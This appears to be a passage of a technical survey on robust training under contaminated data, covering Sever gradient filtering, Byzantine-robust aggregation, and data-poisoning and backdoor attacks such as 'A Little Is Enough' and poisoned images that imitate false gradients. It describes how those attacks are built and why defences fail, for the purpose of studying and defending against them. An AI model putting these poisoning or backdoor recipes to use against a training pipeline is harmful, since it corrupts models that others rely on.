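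The theory of linear regression under Huber's model and the strong adversary is now largely settled, and recent work has moved on to weaker attackers. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, study an attacker who must choose the errors in $y$ without seeing the inputs $x$. A share $\alpha$ of the labels, possibly far below one half, is exactly right. With unlimited computing time, about $d/\alpha$ samples are enough to recover the coefficients exactly, while the best fast algorithms need about $d/\alpha^2$. The paper proves that fast statistical query algorithms need at least about $\sqrt d/\alpha^2$. This supports the idea that fast algorithms need the factor $1/\alpha^2$, but it leaves a wide gap between $\sqrt d$ and $d$. Every algorithm needs about $d/\alpha$ samples anyway, and for $d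 = 10{,}000$ the new bound exceeds that only when fewer than 1% of the labels are right.

Another assumption common in hardness proofs, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, was shown to be false in October 2026. It was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with $n$ variables can be true, needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$. OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation. The hardness results above do not depend on the hypothesis, because the one for the Tukey median assumes only P ≠ NP and the others concern restricted classes of algorithms. But P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial time, and any proof that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that a robust estimator takes *exponential* time to compute no longer establishes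 its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, since, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis are not necessarily false.

The refutation also does not make any robust estimator faster to compute in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

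## What is left of the guarantee when the loss is not convex?

The filter estimates a mean, and training depends on a mean too. Gradient descent stops where the gradients of the training examples average to zero, so an attacker who controls some examples can shift that average and therefore the stopping point. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) uses this connection to add the filter to almost any training procedure.

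### Filtering gradients

Sever works as follows.

1. Train the model in the usual way on the current examples, and call the resulting parameters $w$.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each example's loss at $w$, and the average $\bar g$ of these gradients.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are $g_i - \bar g$.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$.
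5. If the scores are no larger than clean data would produce, return $w$. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the largest score, delete the examples above it, and go back to step 1.

With a random cutoff, an example's chance of deletion is proportional to its score. If the total score is larger than clean data would produce, the bad examples must account for most of it, so on average each round deletes at least as many bad examples as good ones.

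Gradients are more useful than errors for finding the one bad point, at $x=100$, in the earlier six-point regression. The least-squares line misses the good points by between 0.99 and 4.97 but misses the bad point by only 0.55, so deleting the worst-fitting points would delete good ones. The gradient of the squared loss, which is the error multiplied by $x$, is between $-1$ and $-25$ for the good points and $+55$ for the bad one. The bad point's Sever score is about 2,990, almost five times the next highest, so Sever deletes it with high probability. Retraining then gives a slope of 1.

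One could also filter the gradients at every step of training. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that few of these extra filtering passes removed any points, and each pass takes more computation than a step of gradient descent.

### The theorem

Let $\bar f(w)$ be the expected loss on clean data, which is what we want to minimise, and let $\hat f(w)$ be the average loss over the good examples in the sample. The theorem requires losses that are bounded below on a closed set $\mathcal H$ of allowed parameters, and a number $\sigma$ for which two conditions hold at every $w$ in $\mathcal H$:

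- (i) the gradients of the good examples have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction;
- (ii) $\lVert \nabla\hat f(w) - \nabla\bar f(w)\rVert \le \sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the good examples represent the clean distribution well.

Suppose that the training procedure always reaches a point where the gradient of its training loss is at most $\gamma$. Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a point where the gradient of the *clean* loss is at most

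$$\gamma' = \gamma + O(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon).$$

(At the edge of $\mathcal H$, the bound applies only to directions that stay inside.) The number of parameters does not appear in this error. The proof has two cases each time training stops. If the gradients vary too much in some direction, the filter deletes examples. Otherwise, the bad examples cannot have shifted the average gradient far, and since the training gradient is nearly zero, the clean gradient must be small too.

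For a convex loss, a small gradient is enough. A convex function lies above each of its tangents, so if $w^*$ is the true minimum and $\mathcal H$ is convex with radius $r$,

$$\bar f(w) - \bar f(w^*) \;\le\; \nabla\bar f(w)\cdot(w-w^*) \;\le\; 2r\gamma' .$$

If the loss also curves upwards at a rate of at least $\xi$ in every direction, the gap is at most $\gamma'^2/2\xi$. These two bounds are Corollary 2.3 of the paper, up to constants, and they put Sever's answer close to the global minimum. For a non-convex loss, the first inequality fails because the function can dip below its tangent. Theorem 2.1 still holds, but it guarantees only an approximate stationary point.

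### The experiments

For the spam test, Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, on 4,137 Enron emails, each represented by 5,116 numbers. A data-poisoning algorithm generated the outliers under 96 different settings. Without outliers, the test error was 3%. With 1% outliers, Sever's worst test error was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for other defences, such as deleting the examples with the largest loss or the largest gradient.

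With 3% outliers, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. It stayed at or below 7% on 42 of 48 attacks and was much higher on the other six. In those, the first fit classified some of the outliers correctly, which gave them a gradient of zero and hid them from Sever. They began to do damage only after Sever had deleted other outliers and the boundary had moved. A third round of filtering brought the error on all six attacks down to at most 7.4%. (In a network that fits every training example, good and bad gradients alike vanish.)

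The drug-design test fitted ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to 3,084 training examples with 410 features. The outliers were built to push every coefficient to zero. With 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence because they deleted mainly good data.

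Both models have convex losses. The paper's introduction lists neural networks among the models that Sever handles, but its experiments include none.

### What a stationary point promises

About the smallest possible two-layer network has one weight $u$ in the first layer and one weight $v$ in the second. For the input 1 it outputs $uv$. If the correct output is also 1, the squared loss is

$$\ell(u,v) = \tfrac12(uv-1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u} = (uv-1)\,v, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = (uv-1)\,u .$$

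The loss is zero whenever $uv=1$. At $u=v=0$ both derivatives are also zero, but the loss is ½ and the network outputs 0 for every input. A theorem that guarantees only a stationary point does not rule out this solution, even when all the data are clean.

The point $(0,0)$ is a saddle. As $t$ moves away from zero, the loss falls along the line $u=v=t$, where it equals $\tfrac12(t^2-1)^2$, and rises along the line $u=-v=t$, where it equals $\tfrac12(t^2+1)^2$. Gradient descent from a random point nearby normally escapes, because each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the component along $u=v$ by about $1+\eta$.

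An attacker can prevent the escape. At $u=v=t$, with $t$ small, the gradient has length about $\sqrt2\,t$. If the bad examples can change the estimated gradient by up to $\Delta$, they can cancel it wherever $\sqrt2\,t\le\Delta$, so descent never gets away from the saddle. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes this attack for training spread over many machines, some of which send false gradients. The attack works even when the central machine combines the gradients robustly.

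Yin and colleagues' defence repeatedly pushes the parameters in random directions, hard enough that the attacker's error cannot undo the push, and checks whether the parameters then move far. Up to constants, it reaches a point where the gradient is at most $\Delta$ and the curvature in every direction is at least $-\Delta^{2/5}$. The saddle above has a curvature of $-1$ along $u=v$, so the defence cannot stop there if $\Delta$ is small enough. They also prove that a method given only gradients with errors of size $\Delta$ cannot guarantee a gradient below $\Delta/2$ or a curvature above $-\sqrt\Delta/2$.

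### How a minimum can jump

Escaping saddles still leaves poor local minima. Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$ between $-2$ and 2, and every clean example has the loss

$$f(w) = (w^2-1)^2 + 0.1\,w .$$

This has two valleys, near $-1$ and $+1$, and the small tilt $0.1w$ makes the left one deeper. Now let 10% of the examples be outliers with the loss $-w$. The average loss becomes

$$0.9\,f(w) - 0.1\,w = 0.9\,(w^2-1)^2 - 0.01\,w ,$$

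which tilts the other way, so the global minimum is now near $+1$. The table compares this with the convex loss $(w+1)^2$ under the same outliers.

| Contamination fraction | Global minimum with two valleys | Minimum of the convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.012 | −1.000 |
| 0.05 | −1.006 | −0.974 |
| 0.09 | −1.000 | −0.951 |
| 0.10 | +1.001 | −0.944 |

The minimum of the convex loss moves by 0.056 in total. When the loss has two valleys, its minimum barely moves until the contamination fraction passes 1/11, and then it jumps by 2. The influence function does not predict this jump, since it gives a shift of 0.012 at 10% contamination. The outliers' losses are also moderate, staying between $-2$ and 2.

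Gradient descent, however, can end in a local minimum that is not the global one. The contaminated loss still has a local minimum at $-0.999$, and a run that starts near $-1$ ends there, almost unaffected by the outliers. In this example, the result depends far more on the starting point than on the contamination. The outliers move the boundary between the two valleys only from 0.025 to $-0.003$, so if the starting point is uniformly random between $-2$ and 2, they change the final valley in about 0.7% of runs.

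Even a perfect filter can leave the model in the worse valley. Suppose training has ended at $+1.001$ and Sever then deletes every outlier. If retraining continues from the current parameters, it stops at 0.987, where the clean loss is 0.099, although the clean loss in the left valley goes down to $-0.101$. This result is consistent with Sever's theorem, and also with a guarantee about curvature, because 0.987 is a local minimum of the clean loss.

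### How much data the theorem needs

Condition (ii) requires the average gradient of the good examples to be accurate in all $d$ directions of the parameter space. The average of $n$ random vectors, each with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, typically misses the true mean by $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. This error is at most $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ when $n$ is at least $d/\varepsilon$. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a sample of about this size is enough, up to a logarithmic factor and constants that depend on how smooth the losses are.

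ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, has about 25.6 million parameters. At a contamination fraction of 0.01, the required sample size $d/\varepsilon$ is about 2.6 billion images. People usually train ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images, about one two-thousandth as many. By the same rule, ImageNet is large enough for a model with 12,800 parameters.

The rule gives a sufficient sample size, but Sever can work with far less. For the spam data at 1% contamination, $d/\varepsilon$ is about 512,000 emails, and the experiment succeeded with 4,137. The number of parameters may also exaggerate the difficulty. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) explain in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* that the difficulty of estimating a single mean depends on the *effective rank* rather than on $d$. The effective rank is the total variance divided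 by the largest variance in any one direction, so it is much smaller than $d$ if a network's gradients vary mostly in a few directions. But Sever's proof requires accurate averages at every allowed setting of the parameters, which a bound for one mean does not provide.

Condition (i) can also fail for networks. In the two-weight network, suppose the correct output varies between examples with variance 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to $u$ then has variance $v^2$, which grows without limit as $v$ does. So no single $\sigma$ works unless we also limit the size of the weights.

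### Robust starting estimates

Statisticians were using non-convex losses, such as Tukey's biweight and least trimmed squares, long before deep learning. To avoid poor local minima, they start from a robust first estimate, usually the best of many fits to random subsets of $p$ points, where $p$ is the number of coefficients. If they draw $N$ subsets, the chance that at least one contains no outliers is about

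$$1 - \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^p\big)^N .$$

With 20% outliers and 5 coefficients, a subset is clean with probability $0.8^5 = 0.33$, so 12 subsets give a 99% chance that at least one is clean. With 1,000 coefficients, the probability is $0.8^{1000}$, or about $10^{-97}$, and no computer could draw enough subsets.

Splitting the variables into blocks can reduce the number of subsets needed. In *Fast Robust Regression via Orthogonal Block Updates*, Christidis and Salibián-Barrera (2026) give the example of 200 variables and 15% outliers, which would take about $6\times10^{14}$ subsets without splitting. They first transform the variables to make them uncorrelated, then divide them into 20 blocks of 10. They fit the first block robustly, subtract its predictions, fit the next block to what remains, and repeat until every block is fitted. Each block needs only 35 subsets, so the total is about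 693. They then use the combined result as the starting point for a robust fit of all 200 coefficients. Very small blocks would be risky, because an outlier can look ordinary in each block and be extreme only in the combination.

Another approach gets the starting point from a convex loss. Hammouda, Ndaoud and Seghouane (2025), in *Robust Regression Under Adversarial Contamination*, study the Welsch loss, $\frac1\tau\big(1-e^{-\tau t^2/2}\big)$ for an error $t$, which levels off for large errors much as the biweight does. For a single point, the loss is convex only when the error is below $1/\sqrt\tau$. The total loss over the data can have poor local minima, and larger outliers widen the region where these occur and push it further from the truth. But with high probability, the total loss is strictly convex within a fixed distance of the true coefficients. Minimising the absolute loss gives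 an estimate within that distance, and descent from there reaches an estimate with the best possible error, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If the outliers are large enough, their effect disappears from the error bound.

These guarantees require many more data points than coefficients, and they cover only bad values of $y$. As the leverage example showed, absolute loss fails when $x$ is also bad, so Hammouda and colleagues suggest filtering the inputs first.

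Neither approach is easy to apply to a network. ResNet-50 has more parameters than ImageNet has images, so no subset can have one image per parameter, and a smaller subset would not determine the parameters. Fitting one block at a time works in linear regression because the blocks' contributions add up, but the layers of a network act on one another's outputs. The convex first fit has no obvious equivalent either. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest that Sever could use features learned on data known to be clean, in the hope that they remain useful on other data from the same field, but they did not test this.

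### Non-convex problems that keep their guarantees

Robust mean estimation is itself non-convex when written as an optimisation problem. We give each data point a weight of at most $1/((1-\varepsilon)n)$, with the weights summing to 1, and choose the weights that minimise the largest variance in any direction. The problem is non-convex because the variance is measured around the weighted mean, which changes with the weights.

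Even so, every stationary point is nearly optimal if there are few enough outliers. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, prove that if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data are outliers, the variance at a stationary point is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^2/(1-3\varepsilon)^2$ times the smallest possible variance. This factor is 1.65 at 10% contamination and 49 at 30%. Once contamination reaches one third, a local minimum can be arbitrarily bad, though a carefully chosen starting point and step size still work up to one half.

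Oliveira and colleagues explain this in terms of a hidden convex problem, the one we would have if we knew the true mean and measured the variance around it. They show that descent directions computed from the data are good enough to solve the hidden problem, provided the method removes less than a third of the total weight. Their numerical experiments show the same threshold. When the clean data have equal variance in every direction, their methods achieve the best possible error without knowing that variance or how heavy the tails are.

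Linear regression behaves worse. Zhu and colleagues found that the analogous problem has stationary points that are arbitrarily bad even as the contamination fraction tends to zero. They still obtained efficient algorithms by replacing the gradient with another direction, chosen so that when it offers no further improvement towards any allowed set of weights, the current weights are within a constant factor of the best. When the inputs are normally distributed, the proof covers contamination fractions up to about 0.1%. A problem with bad stationary points can therefore still be tractable, but this solution relies on the structure of linear regression.

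*Low-rank matrix sensing* is the task of recovering an unknown $d\times d$ matrix $M$ of low rank $r$ from measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries of $M$. Writing $M = UU^\top$, where $U$ has $r$ columns, makes the squared loss non-convex. However, on clean data every *second-order stationary point*, where the gradient is zero and no direction curves downwards, is a global minimum. The two-weight network has the same property, since its only stationary point that is not a global minimum is the saddle.

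Corruption can destroy this property. An attacker can create bad local minima just by adding well-chosen, correctly measured data, according to earlier work cited in *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024). The paper's algorithm therefore estimates both the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives robustly at each step. If the good measurements contain no noise, it recovers $M$ exactly despite the bad ones. This is possible because the good gradients all shrink to zero as the estimate approaches $M$, so their variance does too, and the robust average becomes increasingly accurate.

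The contamination fraction that the guarantee tolerates shrinks with the cube of the rank, so doubling the rank cuts it by a factor of eight. The general version of the method also needs about $D^2/\varepsilon$ examples for $D$ parameters, because there are $D^2$ second derivatives to estimate. For ResNet-50 at 1% contamination, that would be about $7\times10^{16}$ images. Li and colleagues prove that fast statistical query algorithms for matrix sensing need close to $d^2$ samples even at rank 1. With unlimited computing time, a number proportional to $d$ would be enough.

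*Phase retrieval*, which arises in X-ray crystallography and astronomy, is the problem of recovering a signal $x$ from measurements $(a_i\cdot x)^2$, which don't reveal the sign of $a_i\cdot x$. The expected loss is non-convex, but it is strongly convex near the two solutions $x$ and $-x$. If the $a_i$ are random normal vectors, the vectors $y_ia_i$ vary most in the direction of $x$, where $y_i$ is the measured value. Estimating this direction robustly gives a starting point near a solution, and robust gradient descent then refines this estimate.

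Until recently the robust first step took exponential time. Das and Batra (2026), in *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption*, reduced this to polynomial time by keeping only the vectors below a certain length and then filtering. The method needs a number of samples that grows only slightly faster than the length of the signal, and it tolerates a constant fraction of bad measurements. They describe robust initialisation as the "key and poorly understood component" of such methods.

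Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025) give a more local guarantee for deep networks in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*. Their algorithm alternates between training on a weighted loss and updating the weights, which estimate how likely each example is to be good. Without assuming any distribution for the outliers, they prove that a robust loss enlarges the region from which training converges to an optimum of the outlier-free loss. In one test, they corrupted 80% of the training pixels, and a neural network still reconstructed a three-dimensional scene. A larger region makes a good starting point easier to find, but the theorem applies only to training that starts inside the region, and there is no proof that a randomly initialized network does.

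## Does replacing the average gradient by a robust one protect training?

Sever looks for bad examples only after training has finished. A more direct approach is to treat each training step as robust mean estimation, with the examples' gradients as the data points.

### Robust gradient descent

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues worked this out for classical models in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018). At each step, their algorithm takes a fresh batch, estimates the mean gradient with the halving method of Lai and colleagues, and updates the parameters as usual.

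The estimate is never exact, so every step adds some error. These errors stay under control if the expected loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate in every direction. Let $\theta^*$ be the true minimum, and suppose the estimated gradient at $\theta$ is off by at most $a\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert + b$, with $a$ smaller than that rate. Each step then shrinks the distance to $\theta^*$ by a factor $\kappa<1$ before the new error comes in, and after $t$ steps

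$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert \le \kappa^t\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert + \frac{b}{1-\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.9$, the last term is $10b$ no matter how long training runs. For linear regression with $p$ coefficients and unlimited data, the final error is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon\log p}$ times the noise level if $\varepsilon$ is below a limit that shrinks like $1/\log p$.

Prasad and colleagues simulated regressions with 10% outliers in both $x$ and $y$. The error of robust gradient descent did not grow with the dimension, while the error of every other method they tested did. They also reconstructed photographs of faces partly covered by random blocks. Robust gradient descent had an error of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and a best possible error of 0.05.

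### When some machines send false gradients

Large models often train on many machines at once. Each machine computes a gradient from its own data, and a central server averages the gradients and updates the parameters. Some machines may be faulty or hostile and send anything at all. The literature calls them *Byzantine*, after a classic problem in distributed computing. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed that no rule based on a linear combination of the gradients survives even one such machine. Four other rules are common:

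- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each coordinate separately.
- The *trimmed mean* also works coordinate by coordinate, dropping a fixed share of the values at each end.
- The *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, treats each gradient as a whole.
- *Krum*, Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, selects one machine's gradient. With $n$ machines of which $m$ may be false, it gives each gradient a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours, and takes the gradient with the lowest score.

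Suppose four honest machines send the gradients $(1,2)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$, whose mean is $(2,2)$, and a fifth machine sends $(-40,-40)$. The average of all five is $(-6.4,-6.4)$, so the step would go the wrong way. The coordinate-wise median is $(2,2)$. Krum scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours and returns the gradient with the lowest score. Here $(2,2)$ scores $1+1=2$, $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ each score 3, $(3,3)$ scores 7, and the false gradient scores thousands, so Krum also returns $(2,2)$.

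If the fifth machine instead sends $(1.1,1.1)$, the median is still $(2,2)$. But Krum selects the false gradient, because its score of $0.82+0.82=1.64$ is below 1.82, the lowest score among the honest gradients. The step is then barely half as long as it should be.

### What is proved

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median and the trimmed mean for $m$ machines with $n$ data points each, all honest points coming from one distribution. If a share $\alpha$ of the machines is false and the loss is strongly convex, the trimmed mean reaches an error of order

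$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

leaving out logarithms and the dimension, and no algorithm can do better. With 50 machines, 1,000 points on each and 10% of them false, the two terms are 0.0032 and 0.0045, so the false machines would add less error than ordinary sampling does.

However, if we assume only that the gradients have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the coordinate-wise rules can have an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), while the best possible is $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. This is the $\sqrt d$ problem again, where $d$ is now the number of parameters. Rules with better bounds exist, but any rule whose running time grows as $d^2$ is too slow in practice, according to *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025).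 For a million parameters, $d^2$ is $10^{12}$, and the rule has to run at each of thousands of training steps.

The guarantees are weaker for non-convex losses. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) defines success as reaching an approximate stationary point, and Sever's theorem also guarantees only that.

### How a small bias hides

Robust rules can fail even when every machine sends a correct gradient, because they treat gradients that differ from most of the others as likely errors. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on an unbalanced version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Because gradients from the same class resemble each other, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum kept choosing gradients from the two largest classes,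 and the model never learned the other eight.

An attacker can exploit the same disagreement. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example with honest gradients $-0.1$, $0.1$ and $0.3$, whose mean is $0.1$. If two machines controlled by the attacker send $-4$ and $-2$, the median of all five values is $-0.1$, which has the wrong sign.

In high dimensions, false gradients need not look extreme. Suppose each coordinate of an honest gradient varies independently around its mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about $2d\sigma^2$. If an attacker sends the honest mean shifted by $z\sigma$ in every coordinate, the squared distance from this false gradient to an honest one is about $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$, which is smaller whenever $z<1$. A distance-based rule like Krum therefore ranks the false gradient as more typical than any honest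 one, although it lies $z\sigma\sqrt d$ from the mean. With a million parameters and $z=0.5$, that is $500\sigma$. The honest gradients are even further from the mean, but their errors point in random directions and mostly cancel in an average.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) built this attack in *A Little Is Enough*. The false machines estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own data, so they don't need access to what the honest machines send. The largest shift that fools a median leaves just enough honest values beyond it to form a majority with the false ones. With 24 false machines out of 50, two honest values are enough, and the normal distribution gives a shift of $z=1.75$ standard deviations.

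They tested it on a seven-layer convolutional network with about a million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 across 51 machines that sent updated parameters rather than gradients. The first column of results shows the relative fall from an accuracy of 59.6% when 20% of the machines shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. With Krum, accuracy would drop to about 20%. The second column is for a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, here a bright square in the corner of the image. To plant it, 24% of the machines used shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations. Bulyan is a rule that applies Krum repeatedly and then takes a trimmed mean.

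| Rule | Relative fall in accuracy | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

The plain average did best in both tests because it diluted the false values with all the honest ones, while the robust rules discarded much of the honest data. The plain average is still not a defence, because a single machine can corrupt it by sending an enormous gradient.

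The attack gets easier as training goes on. *Fall of Empires* points out that Krum's convergence proof assumes that the true gradient is longer than some multiple of the noise. Near a stationary point, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, but the noise between batches generally does not.

### Using past gradients

A bias too small to notice in one step can add up over many. After 10,000 steps, independent noise of size $\sigma$ sums to about $100\sigma$, while a constant bias of $0.1\sigma$ sums to $1{,}000\sigma$. The bound for robust gradient descent stays finite because strong convexity keeps pulling the parameters back, but nothing pulls them back in a flat direction. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any rule that does not use information about which machine sent what in earlier rounds can be left with an error of at least order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\delta$ is the share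 of machines that send false gradients, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the gradients and $\mu$ the smallest curvature of the loss. This result covers the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum.

Their remedy is for each machine to send its *momentum*, a running average of its gradients, $m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)g_t$, instead of the latest gradient. If the noise is independent between steps, averaging multiplies its standard deviation by $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$, which is 0.23 for $\beta=0.9$ and 0.07 for $\beta=0.99$. A constant shift of one original standard deviation, which used to be inconspicuous, is now more than 4 of the reduced standard deviations from the mean for $\beta=0.9$ and more than 14 for $\beta=0.99$. The attacker can use a smaller shift to avoid detection, but it does less harm.

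Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum combined with a suitable robust rule converges to a stationary point. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) compared seven values of the momentum coefficient $\beta$ on MNIST, with different data on each machine and the geometric median as the robust rule. Values from 0.9 to 0.99 worked consistently better than lower ones.

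The proof assumes that the same machines send false gradients throughout training. If the set of machines sending false gradients can change every round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. This limits how much momentum can protect against poisoned data, because an example that is used only once in training has no earlier gradients to average.

### When honest sources differ

Averaging gradients over time removes noise but not lasting differences between honest machines. These differences arise, for example, because hospitals have different patients and people type different things on their phones.

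Suppose ten machines train one parameter $w$, and machine $i$ has the loss $\tfrac12(w-a_i)^2$. Nine of them have $a_i=0$, and the tenth sends gradients as if it had $a_{10}=10$. If those gradients are genuine, the $w$ that minimizes the average loss of all ten machines is 1. If they are fake, the best $w$ for the other nine is 0. The server receives the same gradients at every step in both cases, so any method must be off by at least 0.5 in one of them, even if it uses past gradients or each machine has more data.

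The positive guarantees depend on the same spread. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slight variant of Krum has a squared error of at most $6\big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)$ times the honest gradients' mean squared distance from their own mean, where $f$ of the $n$ machines may be false. With 10 false machines out of 50, the factor is 8, so the guarantee is weak when the honest gradients differ widely. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) cites a 2023 impossibility theorem that gives a lower bound on the error of robust mean estimation. This bound rises with both the differences between sources and the size of the model.

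### Model size and poisoning

Most attackers can supply training examples but not gradients. This hardly limits them in linear and logistic regression. In linear regression, an attacker who wants the gradient $g$ at parameters $\theta$ can supply the input $x=g$ with the label $y=\theta^\top g-1$. The prediction is then 1 too high, and the gradient, which is the error times the input, is $g$. One poisoned example can therefore cancel the sum of all the honest gradients at a chosen $\theta$, which makes $\theta$ the minimum of the total loss.

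Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, asked whether robust aggregation prevents this. The theorem covers linear and logistic regression trained by gradient descent with either the geometric median or the *clipped mean*, which shortens every gradient above a set length before averaging. Let $D$ be the number of parameters, $H$ the number of honest examples and $P$ the number of poisoned ones. The conditions are that the honest inputs favour no direction, and that

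$$D\ge 1024,\qquad H\ge 6272\,D\ln D,\qquad D\ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}.$$

Then, for any target model the attacker chooses, with probability at least $1-2/D$, some set of $P$ poisoned examples makes that model a stationary point.

To attack the geometric median in linear regression, the attacker draws ordinary-looking inputs and labels them with the target model. At the target, all $P$ poisoned gradients are zero, so the geometric median is also zero unless the unit vectors along the honest gradients have a sum longer than $P$. Each of these unit vectors lies along its example's input. In high dimensions a random input is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so the vectors mostly cancel and their sum has length at most about $13H/\sqrt D$. Setting this equal to $P$ and squaring gives the factor 169.

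With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, the threshold is $169\times100^2$, or about 1.7 million parameters. Only the ratio $H/P$ enters, so collecting more data of the same quality does not raise it. But at that size the second condition requires about 150 billion honest examples. The proof also works without the second condition whenever

$$P \ge 56\sqrt{2H\ln D} + \frac{12H}{\sqrt D}.$$

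For a linear model with as many parameters as ResNet-50 (25.6 million), 1% poison is then enough if there are at least about 1.8 billion honest examples. With only ImageNet's 1.28 million honest examples, the bound requires about 373,000 poisoned ones, or 29 for every 100 honest ones. The theorem shows that training would stay at the target after reaching it, but doesn't show that training would reach it.

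The experiments suggest that much less poison does damage. With 5,000 honest examples and up to 5,000 parameters, two false gradients badly harmed linear regression with the trimmed mean, a rule the theorem does not cover. *The poison of dimensionality* also reports that, with at most 1% poison, the error of a linear classifier on random features first fell and then rose as the number of features grew, both on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images. In the simulations, the best number of parameters was smaller when there was more poison.

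Hoang argues informally, without a proof, that a network with $k$ classes might be open to the same manipulation above roughly $kH^2/P^2$ parameters. Hoang expects the real threshold to be higher, because a network's gradients tend to point in some directions more than others. An attacker also cannot produce every gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the gradients that images can produce fill only a thin part of a space with a million dimensions.

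### Poisoned images that imitate false gradients

Bouaziz and colleagues tested how much that protects a network. At each training step, their attacker computed a false gradient of the kind Baruch and colleagues used, then adjusted the pixels of a few images to bring their gradients as close to it as possible while keeping the images valid. The attacker knew the current weights and had extra data from the same distribution, but did not see the clean examples in the batch.

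When such images made up 1% of each batch, three out of four training runs of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 diverged. They describe this as the first data poisoning attack to make a neural network useless rather than just somewhat less accurate.

They also tried Multi-Krum, which averages the gradients with the best Krum scores, and set it to tolerate 10% contamination. At 5% contamination, it let through 91% of the poisoned images, and accuracy fell sharply. But it discarded nearly all the images that imitated a cruder attack, a gradient pointing directly uphill, and on the whole it made training more robust.

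Poisoned images did less damage than false gradients sent directly. The attack also failed to break training with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each step. With Adam, 20% poison lowered the best accuracy from 67.1% to 62.1%, and the network reached its best accuracy on the 22nd pass through the data instead of the 4th. A small vision transformer, a different kind of image network, was also harder to damage. The attacker had to make new images at every step using the current weights, which someone who posts pictures online before training begins cannot do.

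## Why do robust losses and trimming fail when a network can fit every example?

Classical robust losses reduce how much a badly fitted example adds to the total loss. This helps only if the outliers stay badly fitted, but a model with enough parameters can fit them exactly.

### Every loss has the same minima

Take five good points at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5$ with $y = x$, and one bad point at $x = 2.5$, $y = 10$. If we fit a line through the origin, least squares gives a slope of 1.31, while absolute loss gives exactly the correct slope of 1.

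Now fit a polynomial with six coefficients. Exactly one such polynomial passes through all six points:

$$f(x) = x - \tfrac{16}{3}(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)(x-5).$$

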